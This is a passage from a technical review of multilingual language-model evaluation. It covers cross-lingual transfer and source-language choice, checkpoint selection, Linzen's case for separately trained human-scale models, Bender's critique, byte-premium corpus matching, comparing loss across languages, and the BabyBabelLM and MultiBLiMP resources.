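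They scored a source language by the share of the in-language result that it recovers, $E_{S\to T}/E_{T\to T}$. Unlike the transfer gap, this ratio accounts for how hard the task is in the target language. On average, English recovers 91.3% with mBERT and 95.6% with mT5-Base. German recovers 2.0 and 2.2 percentage points more than English, and Russian 1.6 and 2.5 more. German also beats English on PAWS-X, by 1.3 and 1.0.

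It is odd that a machine translation should be a better training set than its original, so Turc and colleagues tested whether machine translation itself was helping. They trained models on professional translations of XNLI's test sentences and on machine translations of the same sentences. German was a better training language than English with both kinds of translation. This does not rule out an effect of translation, because XNLI's non-English test items are translations too, and a model may benefit from training on translated text of any kind.

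For Swahili, the best source language for transfer depends on the model. With mBERT, transfer from English reaches 81.2% of the score obtained by training on Swahili itself, and every other source language does worse. With mT5-Base, English reaches 94.0%, but Russian and Chinese do better by 4.0 and 4.8 points.

Question answering is the main exception to the pattern. On the XQuAD languages other than English, German and Russian, mBERT gained 2.8 points of F1 when trained on Russian instead of English, while mT5-Base lost 4.2. One possible reason is that some answers are in English even in the translated tests. In the Greek version, 9.4% of the answers are in Latin letters (such as "Lady Gaga"), and Greek lost the most when the source was not English. Pretraining also matters. A version of mT5 that the team pretrained on much less text, with equal shares for all languages, did slightly better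 when trained on Russian than on English.

The source language also affects comparisons between models. On those XQuAD languages, mT5-Base leads mBERT by 9.5 points when both learn from English (65.1 against 55.6) and by only 2.5 when both learn from Russian. A benchmark that always uses English as the source therefore partly measures how well each model transfers from English in particular.

Replacing English with another single source language would not solve this. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense, 2025) chooses sources separately for each target language. For every word piece in some unlabelled target text, its method finds the five nearest word pieces in a pool of 51 source languages and counts how many come from each dataset. On part-of-speech tagging with mBERT, the five sources it ranks highest give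 an average accuracy of 73.4%, against 58.7% for an older method that relies on shared vocabulary and linguistic features. As few as 25 unlabelled examples are enough for a good ranking if the model represents the target language well.

### Picking the final model on English data

Researchers save several versions of a model during fine-tuning, called checkpoints, and have to choose one. Under strict zero-shot rules, they choose the one that scores best on English development data, a small labelled set kept apart from training. Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Use English Dev*, found that this makes results in other languages close to arbitrary. Four papers had tested the same mBERT on the same document-classification data. Their English scores were within one point, but their Japanese scores ranged from 56.5 to 73.2.

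Keung and colleagues then fine-tuned mBERT ten times, changing only the random seed. On document classification, the English development scores stayed between 96.8 and 97.7, while the French scores ranged from 63.4 to 78.4. Scores varied less on natural language inference, by 3.1 points in Swahili and 4.3 in Thai, compared with 0.9 in English, but the Swahili and Thai variation is still large enough to make an ordinary method look like an improvement.

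They also took pairs of checkpoints whose target-language scores differed by at least half a point, and counted how often the English score moved in the same direction. On XNLI it did so 88% of the time for French, but only 44% for Swahili and 35% for Turkish, both below the 50% expected by chance. They attribute this to the model losing some of the cross-lingual knowledge it gained in pretraining as training on English continues.

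Their remedy is to publish a second, "oracle" score, for which researchers still train on English but choose the checkpoint using development data in the target language. Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023), in *One For All & All For One*, object that this overstates what transfer can achieve without labelled data in the target language, and that anyone who has such data should train on it. They fine-tuned XLM-R with 21 combinations of settings, three times each. On named-entity recognition, the average score fell from 41.1 with one run to 39.9 when they chose the best of ten by English score. Averaging the parameters of ten runs, and of the checkpoints within them, gave 48.4 without any development data, while the oracle reached 49.9. On natural language inference the two were practically equal (78.3 and 78.4). Ruder and colleagues recommend a compromise for XTREME-R, using the development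 data of a single target language.

### The case for transfer benchmarks

There are still good reasons to test transfer from English. Most languages have no labelled data for most tasks, so requiring training data in each language would exclude the languages that most need testing. Even within XTREME, Hu and colleagues could compare transfer with in-language training on only three tasks. Machine translation can supply training data for some languages, but then the quality of the translation system affects the score.

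Another reason to fine-tune only in English is that it takes less compute. XTREME needs six fine-tuning runs per model, since XQuAD and MLQA share their training data. Training separately in every tested language would take 115. A group with one GPU can manage six runs but probably not 115.

Transfer is also useful in itself. A developer who wants an inference system in a language with 1,000 labelled pairs would get 40.2% from mBERT by training on those pairs alone, and 65.9% by training on English examples instead. A benchmark that encourages better transfer can therefore help speakers of such a language, even if it is a poor test of whether a learning method suits all languages equally, which is Linzen's concern.

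Ruder and colleagues go further and defend zero-shot transfer as the most effective way to measure how much multilingual knowledge a pretrained model already has. The evidence for this claim is weaker. In-language training raised mBERT's score on names by 26 points, and ten sentences raised a frozen network's tagging score by 13 points. A zero-shot score is safer to read as a lower bound on what the pretrained model could do with suitable data, and the bound is loose for the simpler tasks.

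Where labelled data is lacking, it can sometimes be created. Lauscher and colleagues estimated that labelling 1,000 sentences would cost about $73 for parts of speech, $60 for names and $280 for parsing. These are rough estimates from published rates, and the work may cost more in languages with few trained annotators.

### Prompts in English or in the tested language

The developer of a prompted model has already chosen its training data and checkpoint. If the developer compared candidate models mainly on English tests, the problem that Keung and colleagues found could recur without the tester noticing. The tester still chooses the language of the instructions, and recent results on that choice conflict.

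*Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) compared English system prompts (general instructions that come before the question) with translations into the language of each question, for three models on three benchmarks. English prompts gave marginally lower accuracy on average, and accuracy varied significantly more from language to language. By contrast, *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) found that English prompts did consistently better for two open models, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions about how people in different cultures respond emotionally. Matching the prompt to the language of the data brought no reliable gain.

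The effect of prompt language seems to depend on the language tested and the model. *BHRAM-IL* (2025) tested four Indian languages and found that prompts in those languages lowered performance overall compared with English prompts, but less so for models built for Indian languages. Prompts in the Indian languages also reduced the number of answers in the wrong language, which a score for factual accuracy alone would not show. For well-resourced languages, the choice may hardly matter. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's translations of journalism between Spanish and Chinese had mean quality scores of 8.33 with English and Spanish prompts and 8.20 with Chinese ones.

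*CulturALL* (2026) translated questions about everyday situations in 14 languages into English, along with their instructions. Accuracy was 36.40% with the English versions, 8.08% lower than with the originals. According to the paper, this is probably because translation removes cultural context. Translating everything into English to help a model may therefore make the questions harder.

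## Why train and test a model separately in each language?

Even after in-language training, a multilingual model may owe some of its skill in Swahili to the English text in its pretraining. Tal Linzen's proposal to train a separate model in each language rules this out. Linzen's scientific aim is to find out whether researchers are getting closer to a system that learns language from as little exposure as people need and handles new sentences and tasks as people would.

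### From leaderboards to separate training

The argument begins with SuperGLUE, an English benchmark that, like XTREME, ranks models by their average score across tasks. When Linzen was writing, Google's T5 led with 88.9%, just below the human score of 89.8% and more than 20 points above BERT, an earlier Google model. Linzen attributes the improvement over BERT mainly to scale. Both models are transformers (the type of neural network behind most current language models) and have similar training objectives, but T5's training corpus was about 40 times as large as BERT's.

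| Learner | Words in the corpus or heard | Multiple of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| A child in the United States, up to age 12 | Up to 100 million | 1 |
| BERT (2018) | 3.3 billion | 33 |
| XLNet (2019) | 13 billion | 130 |
| RoBERTa (2019) | 28 billion | 280 |
| T5 (2019) | 130 billion | 1,300 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion word pieces | 150,000 |

Linzen estimated the figures for XLNet, RoBERTa and T5 from file sizes, assuming 5.7 characters per English word, including the space. The row for Llama 3 comes from *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an updated version of the argument that Linzen co-wrote.

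SuperGLUE ranks models only by their test scores, so it doesn't separate the effects of learning method, corpus and computing budget. Linzen accepts that this ranking is useful to an engineer who wants a finished model. But a method that learned a great deal from 50 million words would still rank below T5, so researchers would have little incentive to develop it. XTREME has the same problem, since teams may pretrain on as much text as they like. Linzen therefore wants standard pretraining corpora of moderate size, with separate leaderboards for progressively smaller subsets, some under 100 million words. These leaderboards would reward sample efficiency, or learning more from the same amount of data.

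Researchers could do all this in English alone, so the case for other languages needs two more premises. First, a method tuned on English can be sample-efficient in English but inefficient in other languages. Second, people can learn any language without learning English first. A method that learns as people do should be able to do the same, and researchers can't test this with a multilingual model. Linzen concludes that researchers should build matched corpora and tests in several languages, then train and test a model separately in each one.

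Linzen gives no formula, but the proposal is easy to write down. Let $A$ be a learning method, $D_\ell$ the training corpus in language $\ell$, and $A(D_\ell)$ the model that results. If $s_\ell$ is the score on that language's test, the average over $L$ languages is

$$G(A)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}s_\ell\big(A(D_\ell)\big).$$

Unlike XTREME's composite, $G$ averages the scores of $L$ different models that have only their learning method in common.

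Linzen accepts a composite score that averages over languages, citing XTREME as the example, but also asks for a breakdown by task and grammatical phenomenon beside any headline number. Linzen does not dismiss research on transfer from English. The disagreement is over what data the models should be trained on.

Linzen also prefers tests that experts write to probe particular kinds of knowledge, with any fine-tuning done on a separate dataset. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test items, so any accidental pattern in the training items also occurs in the test items. For instance, people paid to write contradictions often just add "not", so a model can score well by labelling any pair with "not" in its second sentence as a contradiction. After fine-tuning on the English inference data that XTREME also uses, BERT tends to conclude that "the detective followed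 the suspect" entails "the suspect followed the detective".

### How much language people need

The figure of under 100 million words is based on a few studies of children. Linzen cites recordings of one professor's child, who heard or produced about 8 million words between the ages of 9 and 24 months, and an estimate of about 3 million words a year for children in poorer Western families. Wilcox and colleagues give a range of 3 to 7 million a year, or 36 to 84 million by age 12. Linzen's estimate that people hear fewer than 100 million words before adulthood may be slightly low, because a person would pass 100 million at about 16 at the rate of the professor's child. The difference is very small compared with 130 billion.

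Some children are spoken to far less. Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019) found in *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population* that among the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, adults and older children talk to a child under four for less than a minute per daylight hour. Linzen remarks that far fewer languages would count as low-resource if language systems were as sample-efficient as Tsimane children. This probably overstates the contrast, because the children can also overhear speech to other people, who are spoken to about four times as much.

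In 2020 Linzen could only speculate about whether transformers would learn much from so little text. Since 2023, teams in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that Linzen helps to organise, have trained models on at most 100 million words. A common test uses minimal pairs, in which two sentences differ in one detail and only one is grammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Wilcox and colleagues report that the best English models in the first round scored within a few percentage points of people on tests of grammar.

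Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reach a less favorable conclusion in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. In the studies they review, the best model scores 81% on the standard English minimal pairs after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score nearly 90%. On tests of how English forms questions, models trained on child-sized corpora hardly beat chance. They also note that children reach adult-like syntax by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words, and hear each sentence only once, whereas developers often run a model through its corpus ten times. Transformers can evidently learn much of English grammar from a human amount of text, but they still need more exposure than a child. All the models in the first BabyLM round were trained on English, so its results don't show whether the same methods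 would work as well in Turkish.

### Bender on methods that look general

The premise that a method may suit English in particular comes from Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington whom Linzen cites. In the 2000s, researchers often called their programs language-independent because the code contained no rules of English. Bender (2009), in *Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent*, argued that a program without such rules can still depend on the properties of English.

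Bender's main example is the n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words before it by counting sequences in a corpus. It can run on any language once the text is split into words, but it works best when words have few forms and keep a fairly fixed order, as in English. Turkish puts "from our houses" into one word, *evlerimizden*. Any such long form is rare in a corpus, and the model treats *evlerimizden* as unrelated to *evlerimiz*, "our houses". In a language with freer word order, related words also fall outside the model's short window more often.

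Another case is a program by Dasgupta and Ng that splits words into roots and endings without labelled data. They tested it in four languages, which was unusually thorough for 2007. In Turkish and Finnish, it beat the best systems from a recent competition but scored only 66.2 and 66.5, compared with 79.4 in English. Bender speculates that there are two reasons for the gap. The program finds an ending by checking whether the rest of the word also occurs alone, as "walk" does in "walking", but Turkish and Finnish verbs appear without endings much less often. Many endings in these languages also change their vowels to match the root (the Turkish plural is *-ler* in *evler*, "houses", but *-lar* in *atlar*, "horses"), so the program may treat one ending as two. These possible reasons show how an assumption based on English can enter a method unnoticed.

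Bender (2011), in *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP*, concludes that a method that can be applied to another language does not necessarily work there, and that only testing can show whether it does. Ideally, researchers would keep some languages, chosen from different families, entirely out of development, as they do with test data. Only 2 of the 217 papers Bender surveyed from two conferences did so. At one of the conferences, 45 papers studied only English, and 33 of them never directly named the language. Colleagues later coined the term "Bender Rule" for the advice to always state which language a paper studies, as Bender recounts in The Gradient's *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*.

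Bender wants developers to use linguists' knowledge of how languages vary, and would accept a system that identifies the type of language and adjusts its settings to match. Linzen leaves the design open and relies on the tests to expose a bias. Bender also expects a language-independent system to work about equally well in every language, while Linzen's average could rise through gains in English alone.

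Unequal scores don't prove that a method is biased, however. Programs that convert spelling into sounds do worse in English than in German or Dutch because English spelling is less regular. Bender argues that developers should look for hidden assumptions in the method before accepting such an explanation. Current models have overcome some of the old weaknesses because they work with pieces of words and much longer contexts. In her essay in The Gradient, Bender grants that models built on sequences of characters have less trouble with words that take many forms. Experiments with separately trained models are needed to determine whether current models still favour English.

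### Objections to the scientific aim

Many people grow up with two or more languages, but people can also learn from just one, so a human-like learning method should be able to do so too. Linzen's premise is only that nobody needs to learn English first, which is as true of a child raised in Catalan and Spanish as of one raised in Spanish alone. Bilingual learning can be tested as a further condition.

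A bilingual benchmark would have to fix the order of the training text as well as the amount in each language, because order can change the results. In *Language Exposure Matters*, Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained small models on 100 million words' worth of English, Dutch and Chinese Wikipedia text, either mixed from the start or with one language first and all three afterwards. Mixing from the start gave a higher average score in all 15 comparisons. When English made up 80% of the text, the average was 3.29 points higher, and the Dutch score was 46.6 instead of 40.8. Hwang and colleagues ran each configuration only once and do not present the models as simulations of bilingual people.

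BabyLM has moved towards mixtures of languages. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced its first multilingual track, in which teams train one model on English, Dutch and Chinese together, partly to study transfer between them. This differs from the separate training in each language that Linzen, one of BabyLM's organisers, called for in 2020. Some teams do train on a single language other than English. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), for example, describes a French-only model.

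A more serious difficulty is that children also see, touch and interact, so comparing word counts may be unfair to the models. Linzen accepts this, but doubts that any plausible amount of other information could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion. On this view, researchers should add images and interaction to the training data and measure how much they help. So far they have helped little. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry in BabyLM's earlier image-and-text track beat the organisers' baselines. However, there were few entries, and captioned pictures are a poor substitute for seeing an object while a parent points to it.

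Linzen has since conceded more on this point. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) notes that most people know bananas are yellow from seeing them, so fully human-like predictions may require more than ordinary text. The objection weakens any claim that a text-only model learns like a child. It matters less for comparisons between languages, because the Turkish and English models are both trained without images. If one of them learns much less from matched text, the lack of images is unlikely to be the main reason.

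### Objections to using it to choose products

A company that serves customers in 40 languages wants one model, and so do users who switch between languages. Training 40 separate models would multiply the company's work, and their scores would not measure the performance of the single model it sells. That is a good reason not to use Linzen's method to choose a product, and Linzen doesn't suggest doing so. The proposed leaderboard would supplement the existing ones. It could still help developers by showing that a design they plan to use for all 40 languages learns some of them poorly even from adequate data.

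Separate training also prevents a model for a language with little text from learning from related languages. A developer who wants the best possible system in such a language has no reason to leave those languages out. A scientist may need to leave them out, because measuring the benefit of adding a related language requires comparison with a model trained without it. Wilcox and colleagues consider better sample efficiency essential for low-resource languages because it would reduce the need for text from related ones.

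This objection does limit the science in one respect, because researchers cannot train a separate model for a language with almost no text. But a human-sized corpus of 100 million words is a fairly modest requirement. At Linzen's rate of 5.7 characters per word, the 1.6 GiB of Swahili in XLM-R's training data would be about 300 million words and the 0.4 GiB of Somali about 75 million. Longer words would lower both figures, but Swahili should still have enough, and Somali would come close. Most of the languages in Joshi and colleagues' lowest class have no prospect of a corpus that size, so conclusions about "any language" would rest on a sample that favours written languages with a presence online.

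Finally, the method that works best with 100 million words of training text may not be the best with 15 trillion. Having many word forms is a greater disadvantage when there is little training text, so a disadvantage in Turkish at small scale could shrink or vanish with more data. Oh and Linzen describe a reversal of this kind. Among earlier, smaller models, those that predicted words more accurately also better explained how long people take to read each word, but among the larger models studied since about 2022, those that predict words more accurately have explained reading times less well.

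For Linzen's purpose, such reversals are a reason to train models on a human-scale amount of text. Linguists have long argued over whether children hear enough speech to learn grammar from it or need some inborn knowledge. A model that learns a rule from 100 million words is evidence that this much language can be enough, but a model trained on thousands of times more is little evidence of what a child could learn. The objection does hold for someone choosing a product. Developers use small training runs to forecast how one kind of model improves with scale, which helps them decide how large a model to build and how much text to give it. These forecasts don't establish that the better of two small Turkish models will still be better when both are scaled up.

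## How can training corpora in different languages be matched?

Training a separate model in each language tests a method fairly only if the models are trained on comparable text. A researcher with 100 million words of English must decide how much Turkish or Chinese is equivalent. Matching by words, tokens or bytes gives three different answers, and corpora of the same size can still differ in subject and style.

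### What should be equal?

Matching corpora by word count is misleading because languages such as Turkish and Finnish put more into a word than English does. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) compares debates of the European Parliament in 21 languages. The same content takes 0.89 million words in Portuguese, 0.75 million in English and 0.52 million in Finnish. A Finnish corpus with as many words as an English one would therefore have about 44% more content. Chinese script has no spaces between words, so it is not obvious what to count.

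Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words produced by a program called a tokenizer. A tokenizer gets its vocabulary from sample text, so one built mostly on English breaks Finnish into many short pieces. Using a separate tokenizer for each language helps, but the number of tokens in a sentence can still change with the tokenizer's algorithm, vocabulary size and amount of sample text. For each of 98 languages, *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports on 28 tokenizers that differ in these settings.

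Developers often give corpus sizes in bytes, as XLM-R's did. In UTF-8, the usual text encoding, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a letter in any other script takes two or more. A Georgian letter takes three, and a Georgian model trained on the same number of bytes as an English model would get less than a quarter of the content. A Chinese character also takes three bytes, but Chinese needs far fewer characters to express the same thing, so its byte counts are close to those of English.

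The most direct solution is to train every model on translations of the same text, but very little such text exists. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is available in more than 500 languages but is far too short to train on. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues used the Bible and parliamentary debates instead in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019). The English Bible has fewer than a million words, about 1% of what Linzen's proposal calls for, and neither source resembles everyday language. Translators also add and remove information because languages differ in what speakers must specify. For example, English speakers normally have to show whether a noun is singular or plural, while speakers of some other languages have to show how they know what they are saying.

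Two corpora with equal amounts of content are still poorly matched if one is a children's library and the other an encyclopedia. Deshpande and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch hurt transfer. Most researchers therefore approximate a match by collecting similar types of text in each language and adjusting the number of bytes so that the amount of content is about the same.

### The byte premium

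The usual adjustment comes from Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*. They define the byte premium of a language $A$ as the number of bytes it needs to express some content, divided by the number that English needs:

$$BP_A = \frac{\text{Bytes}_A}{\text{Bytes}_{\text{English}}}.$$

English has a premium of 1. The BabyLM organisers' example uses a premium of 1.0516 for Dutch and 0.9894 for Chinese, so 100 MB of English corresponds to about 105 MB of Dutch and 98.9 MB of Chinese. Dividing the premiums of two other languages compares them directly, so Dutch needs $1.0516/0.9894 \approx 1.06$ times as many bytes as Chinese.

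To estimate the premiums, Arnett and colleagues took up to 100,000 pairs of matching text segments for each of 2,656 language pairs from NLLB, a large collection of translations. They computed the average ratio of bytes for each language pair. These ratios may be inconsistent with one another, so they chose the 188 premiums, one per language, whose quotients best fit all the measured ratios by squared error. Without this step, a researcher adding Chinese to a corpus of English and Arabic could calculate different amounts of Chinese text depending on which of the two languages they compared it with. For languages outside NLLB, they used two smaller collections, including the Bible, which brought the total to 1,155 languages.

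| Language | Byte premium | English equivalent of 1 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.10 | 196 MB |
| Georgian | 4.34 | 231 MB |
| Hindi | 2.37 | 422 MB |
| Russian | 1.82 | 549 MB |
| Somali | 1.42 | 703 MB |
| Japanese | 1.32 | 756 MB |
| Swahili | 1.07 | 935 MB |
| Turkish | 1.04 | 957 MB |

The correction can be large even for a language written in the Latin alphabet. The Somali text in XLM-R's training data, about 75 million words at Linzen's rate, is equivalent to only 53 million English words. Much of the premium in other scripts comes from the encoding. Ordinary file compression reduces a premium of 4.0 to about 1.7.

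If a language has no parallel text at all, Arnett and colleagues split the premium into parts:

$$BP_A = \frac{\text{Bytes}_A}{\text{Chars}_A}\times\frac{\text{Chars}_A}{\text{Chars}_{\text{English}}}\times\frac{\text{Chars}_{\text{English}}}{\text{Bytes}_{\text{English}}}.$$

About twenty lines of ordinary text are enough to measure the first factor, and the third is a constant. The second is predicted from the script, the language family and how evenly the language uses its characters. The typical error in the premium is 0.26 for scripts shared by at least five languages in the data, and 0.59 for rarer scripts. For a language whose true premium is 1.1, an error of 0.26 would change the size of its corpus by about a quarter.

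### How reliable is the premium?

Premiums calculated from NLLB, the Bible and FLORES-200 (a translation test set in some 200 languages) agree fairly well, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.94. Those from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights are quite different, and their correlation with the Bible premiums is only 0.18. Arnett and colleagues suggest that the Declaration's twenty or so lines are too few and too specialised, and they exclude it.

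Even when the correlation is high, the premium for a single language can be badly wrong, because much of the correlation comes from the big differences between scripts. In the NLLB figures, Irish has a premium of 1.97 and Scottish Gaelic 0.99. The two languages are closely related and use the same alphabet, so poorly matched Irish sentence pairs are a more likely cause than a real twofold difference in the bytes needed. Using this premium would give an Irish model about twice as much text as it should have. Smaller discrepancies also occur in well-studied languages. For Chinese, BabyLM's example uses 0.989, while the corpus that supplies its Chinese text lists 0.936.

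There is also little direct evidence that matching corpora by byte premium equalises what models learn from them. Arnett and colleagues found that adjusted data sizes predicted the benchmark scores of ten multilingual models in 22 languages slightly better than raw sizes did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) criticises other evidence for the adjustment because the models compared also differed in tokenizer, size and choice of languages. It suggests a cleaner experiment that would train two models in each language, one on 10 MiB of text and the other on 10 MiB times the premium.

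The premium is still the standard tool despite this. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) uses it to give each language the equivalent of about 1 GB of English for its smaller models. The larger models need the equivalent of 7 billion English tokens, but the web collection that supplies the text has only about a quarter of the Urdu required, so the Urdu models are trained on the same text three or four times. This evens out the amount of text processed, but the Urdu text is still much less varied than the English.

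### Comparing loss across languages

Once the models are trained, researchers need a score that means the same thing in every language. The obvious candidate is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts new text. If the model gives the next token a probability of $p$, the loss on that token is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of 1/16 has a loss of 4 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if 16 tokens were equally likely.

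Perplexity per token works for comparing two models of one language that share a tokenizer. Across languages it breaks down, because the tokens are different units. Suppose an English model predicts a sentence of ten tokens at 4 bits each, and a Turkish model predicts the translation at a total cost of 42 bits. The Turkish perplexity then depends on how many tokens the sentence has:

| Sentence | Tokens | Bits per token | Perplexity | Total bits |
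|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| Turkish, few long tokens | 6 | 7 | 128 | 42 |
| Turkish, many short tokens | 14 | 3 | 8 | 42 |

By perplexity, the Turkish model looks eight times worse than the English one with the first tokenizer and twice as good with the second. The Turkish model's total number of bits is the same with both tokenizers, and only 5% higher than the English model's.

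The remedy is to add up the bits over a set of parallel sentences and leave out the division by tokens. For language $\ell$, with $s_{i,\ell}$ as the version of sentence $i$ in that language, the total is

$$I_\ell = -\sum_i \log_2 P_\ell(s_{i,\ell}) = -\sum_i\sum_t \log_2 P_\ell(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where the inner sum runs over the tokens $w_t$ of the sentence. The lower the total, the better the model predicts that content. The model has to predict every character for this to be fair. If it could replace a rare word with a symbol for "unknown", it would get the hardest parts of the text almost for free.

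Cotterell and colleagues divide the total by the number of characters in the English version, which gives bits per English character. If the English sentence in the example has 40 characters, the scores are 1.00 for English and 1.05 for Turkish. The divisor is the same for every language, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Dividing a model's total bits by each language's own character count affects the comparison between languages, because some spell the same sounds with more letters. The Czech word *puč* and its German equivalent *Putsch* might take a model the same number of bits to encode, but German would get half as many bits per character because its spelling is twice as long. In Cotterell and colleagues' results, French looks easier than English when its bits are divided by its own character count (0.78 bits per character against 0.85), but harder when they are divided by the character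 count of the English text (0.92 against 0.85).

Some test sets lack translations of certain sentences, and a language that is missing the hard ones would look easier than it is. Mielke and colleagues deal with this by estimating two things at once. They model the bits for sentence $i$ in language $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = n_i \, e^{d_j} \, e^{\varepsilon_{ij}},$$

where $n_i$ is the amount of information in the sentence, $d_j$ the difficulty of the language for this kind of model, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ random variation. A missing hard sentence then no longer lowers the estimate for the language. The same method let them compare translated text with text in its original language, and under the strictest controls the translations were no easier to predict.

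Parallel sentences have the same meaning but not the same wording, and a model's loss depends on wording. In *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026) compared an English model's loss on about 2,000 English news sentences with a German model's loss on four human translations of each. For 47% of the sentences, the English loss fell between the lowest and highest German losses, so the choice of translation decided which language looked easier. When they put the German version with the lowest loss for each sentence into one test set and the version with the highest loss into another, German had a lower loss than English on the first set and a higher loss on the second.

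This is a worst case, since no ordinary test set consists only of the easiest translations. German had the lower average loss on all four sets as the translators had made them. Poelman and de Lhoneux measured loss per token, bits per character and the rank of the correct token in this test, not total bits, but totals are sensitive to wording too, because a longer translation usually takes more bits. In another of their experiments, French had a lower loss per token than English but did much worse than the other languages in bits per English character, because its translations were long. A small difference in total bits between two languages may therefore come from the translators. Even a large difference doesn't show whether the model is worse or the text contains more information.

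### BabyBabelLM

Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2025), in *BabyBabelLM*, made the most ambitious attempt so far to build matched corpora on a human scale. Their collection covers 45 languages and aims to approximate what a person hears and reads while growing up. They used byte premiums to set the size of each corpus and sorted the languages into three tiers:

| Tier | Equivalent in English words | Languages | Examples |
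|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 million | 9 | English, Chinese, Dutch, Persian |
| 2 | 10 million | 15 | Japanese, Greek, Basque, Welsh |
| 3 | 1 million | 21 | Turkish, isiZulu, Balinese, Korean |

The corpora in a tier differ widely in megabytes. English has 539 MB and Bulgarian, with a premium of 1.81, has 981 MB. To compare languages from different tiers, a researcher has to cut down the larger corpora, so a comparison of English with Turkish can use only about a million words' worth of each.

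For most languages, someone who knew the language led the search for sources. The team started with transcripts of adults talking to children and added conversations that a child might overhear, school materials, children's books, children's encyclopedias and subtitles of children's programmes. They left out stories generated by language models because such text is less varied than human language. Most languages had too little of this material, so the team filled the rest of each corpus mainly with film and television subtitles, excluding crime, horror and adult films. Where there weren't enough subtitles, they used Wikipedia and other web text.

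The corpora in a tier therefore have about the same amount of content but very different kinds of text. The shares below follow from the token counts that Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues list:

| Language | Speech transcripts | School materials | Books, wikis, news, children's subtitles | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 79% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| English | 37% | 0% | 42% | 21% |
| German | 8% | under 1% | 7% | 85% |
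| Dutch | 3% | 17% | 17% | 63% |
| Persian | 0% | 96% | under 1% | 4% |

The categories are also loosely defined. The Chinese transcripts include YouTube videos and podcasts. The Dutch school materials include exams for teenagers, whereas the Persian ones are web pages that a classifier rated as suitable for schoolchildren. The Arabic corpus mixes several dialects whose speakers often can't understand one another. For 16 of the 45 languages, the team used only general multilingual collections.

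Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may confound comparisons between languages and advise researchers to take them into account. A Persian model might do worse than a Chinese one on everyday grammar simply because it learned from school texts rather than conversation. Comparisons among German, French, Bulgarian and Indonesian are probably safer, since padding makes up between 78% and 85% of each corpus. Bazin and colleagues also point out that researchers have not agreed on how much of a realistic corpus should be speech, or how much of that speech should be addressed to children.

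### Minimal pairs in 101 languages

Minimal pairs avoid the problem of comparing loss between languages, because each pair consists of two sentences in the same language. The score is the share of pairs the model passes, and guessing gives 50% in every language. The tests still have to be comparable across languages, however.

The best-known sets of minimal pairs for single languages are not matched with each other. *RuBLiMP* (2024) lists how researchers made them. The English set, BLiMP, has 67 types of pair, with 1,000 pairs of each that a program generated from templates. The Japanese set collects examples from linguistics publications, and one of the Chinese sets adapts English templates. The sets also cover different parts of grammar, so a score of 80% on the English set is not equivalent to 80% on the Japanese set.

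Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, instead apply one procedure to every language. It covers a single area of grammar, the agreement of a verb or participle with its subject, as in "the boys walk" and the ungrammatical "the boys walks". The procedure has four steps:

1. A program searches Universal Dependencies, the collection of grammatically labelled texts that XTREME also uses, for sentences with a suitable subject and verb.
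2. It checks whether the language really requires agreement, by counting how often subjects and verbs match in those texts.
3. It replaces the verb with a form that doesn't match, which it finds in the same texts or in UniMorph, a database of word forms.
4. It keeps at most 100 pairs for each condition (such as singular subjects before the verb), giving preference to unusual sentences so that the set is varied.

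Turkish shows why the second step is necessary. When a plural subject comes before the verb, the Dutch verb is plural in 98.9% of cases and the Turkish verb in only 16.1%. Both forms are correct in Turkish, so a test that treated the singular as an error would penalise a model that had learned normal Turkish usage. The program therefore drops a condition if matching forms make up significantly less than 90% of cases. It keeps uncertain cases, but in 14 of the 101 languages no condition is clearly above that threshold.

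The resulting 128,321 pairs don't test the same things in every language. Ninety languages have pairs for number agreement between subject and verb, 87 for person and 34 for gender. English verbs don't mark gender, so the English score leaves it out. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues found that models are more confident about person than about the other two, perhaps because "I" and "you" belong to a small, fixed set of words. A language with many person pairs may therefore get a higher average even if the model is no better at its grammar. The number of pairs also varies greatly between languages, and a score from a few dozen pairs is much less certain than one from several hundred.

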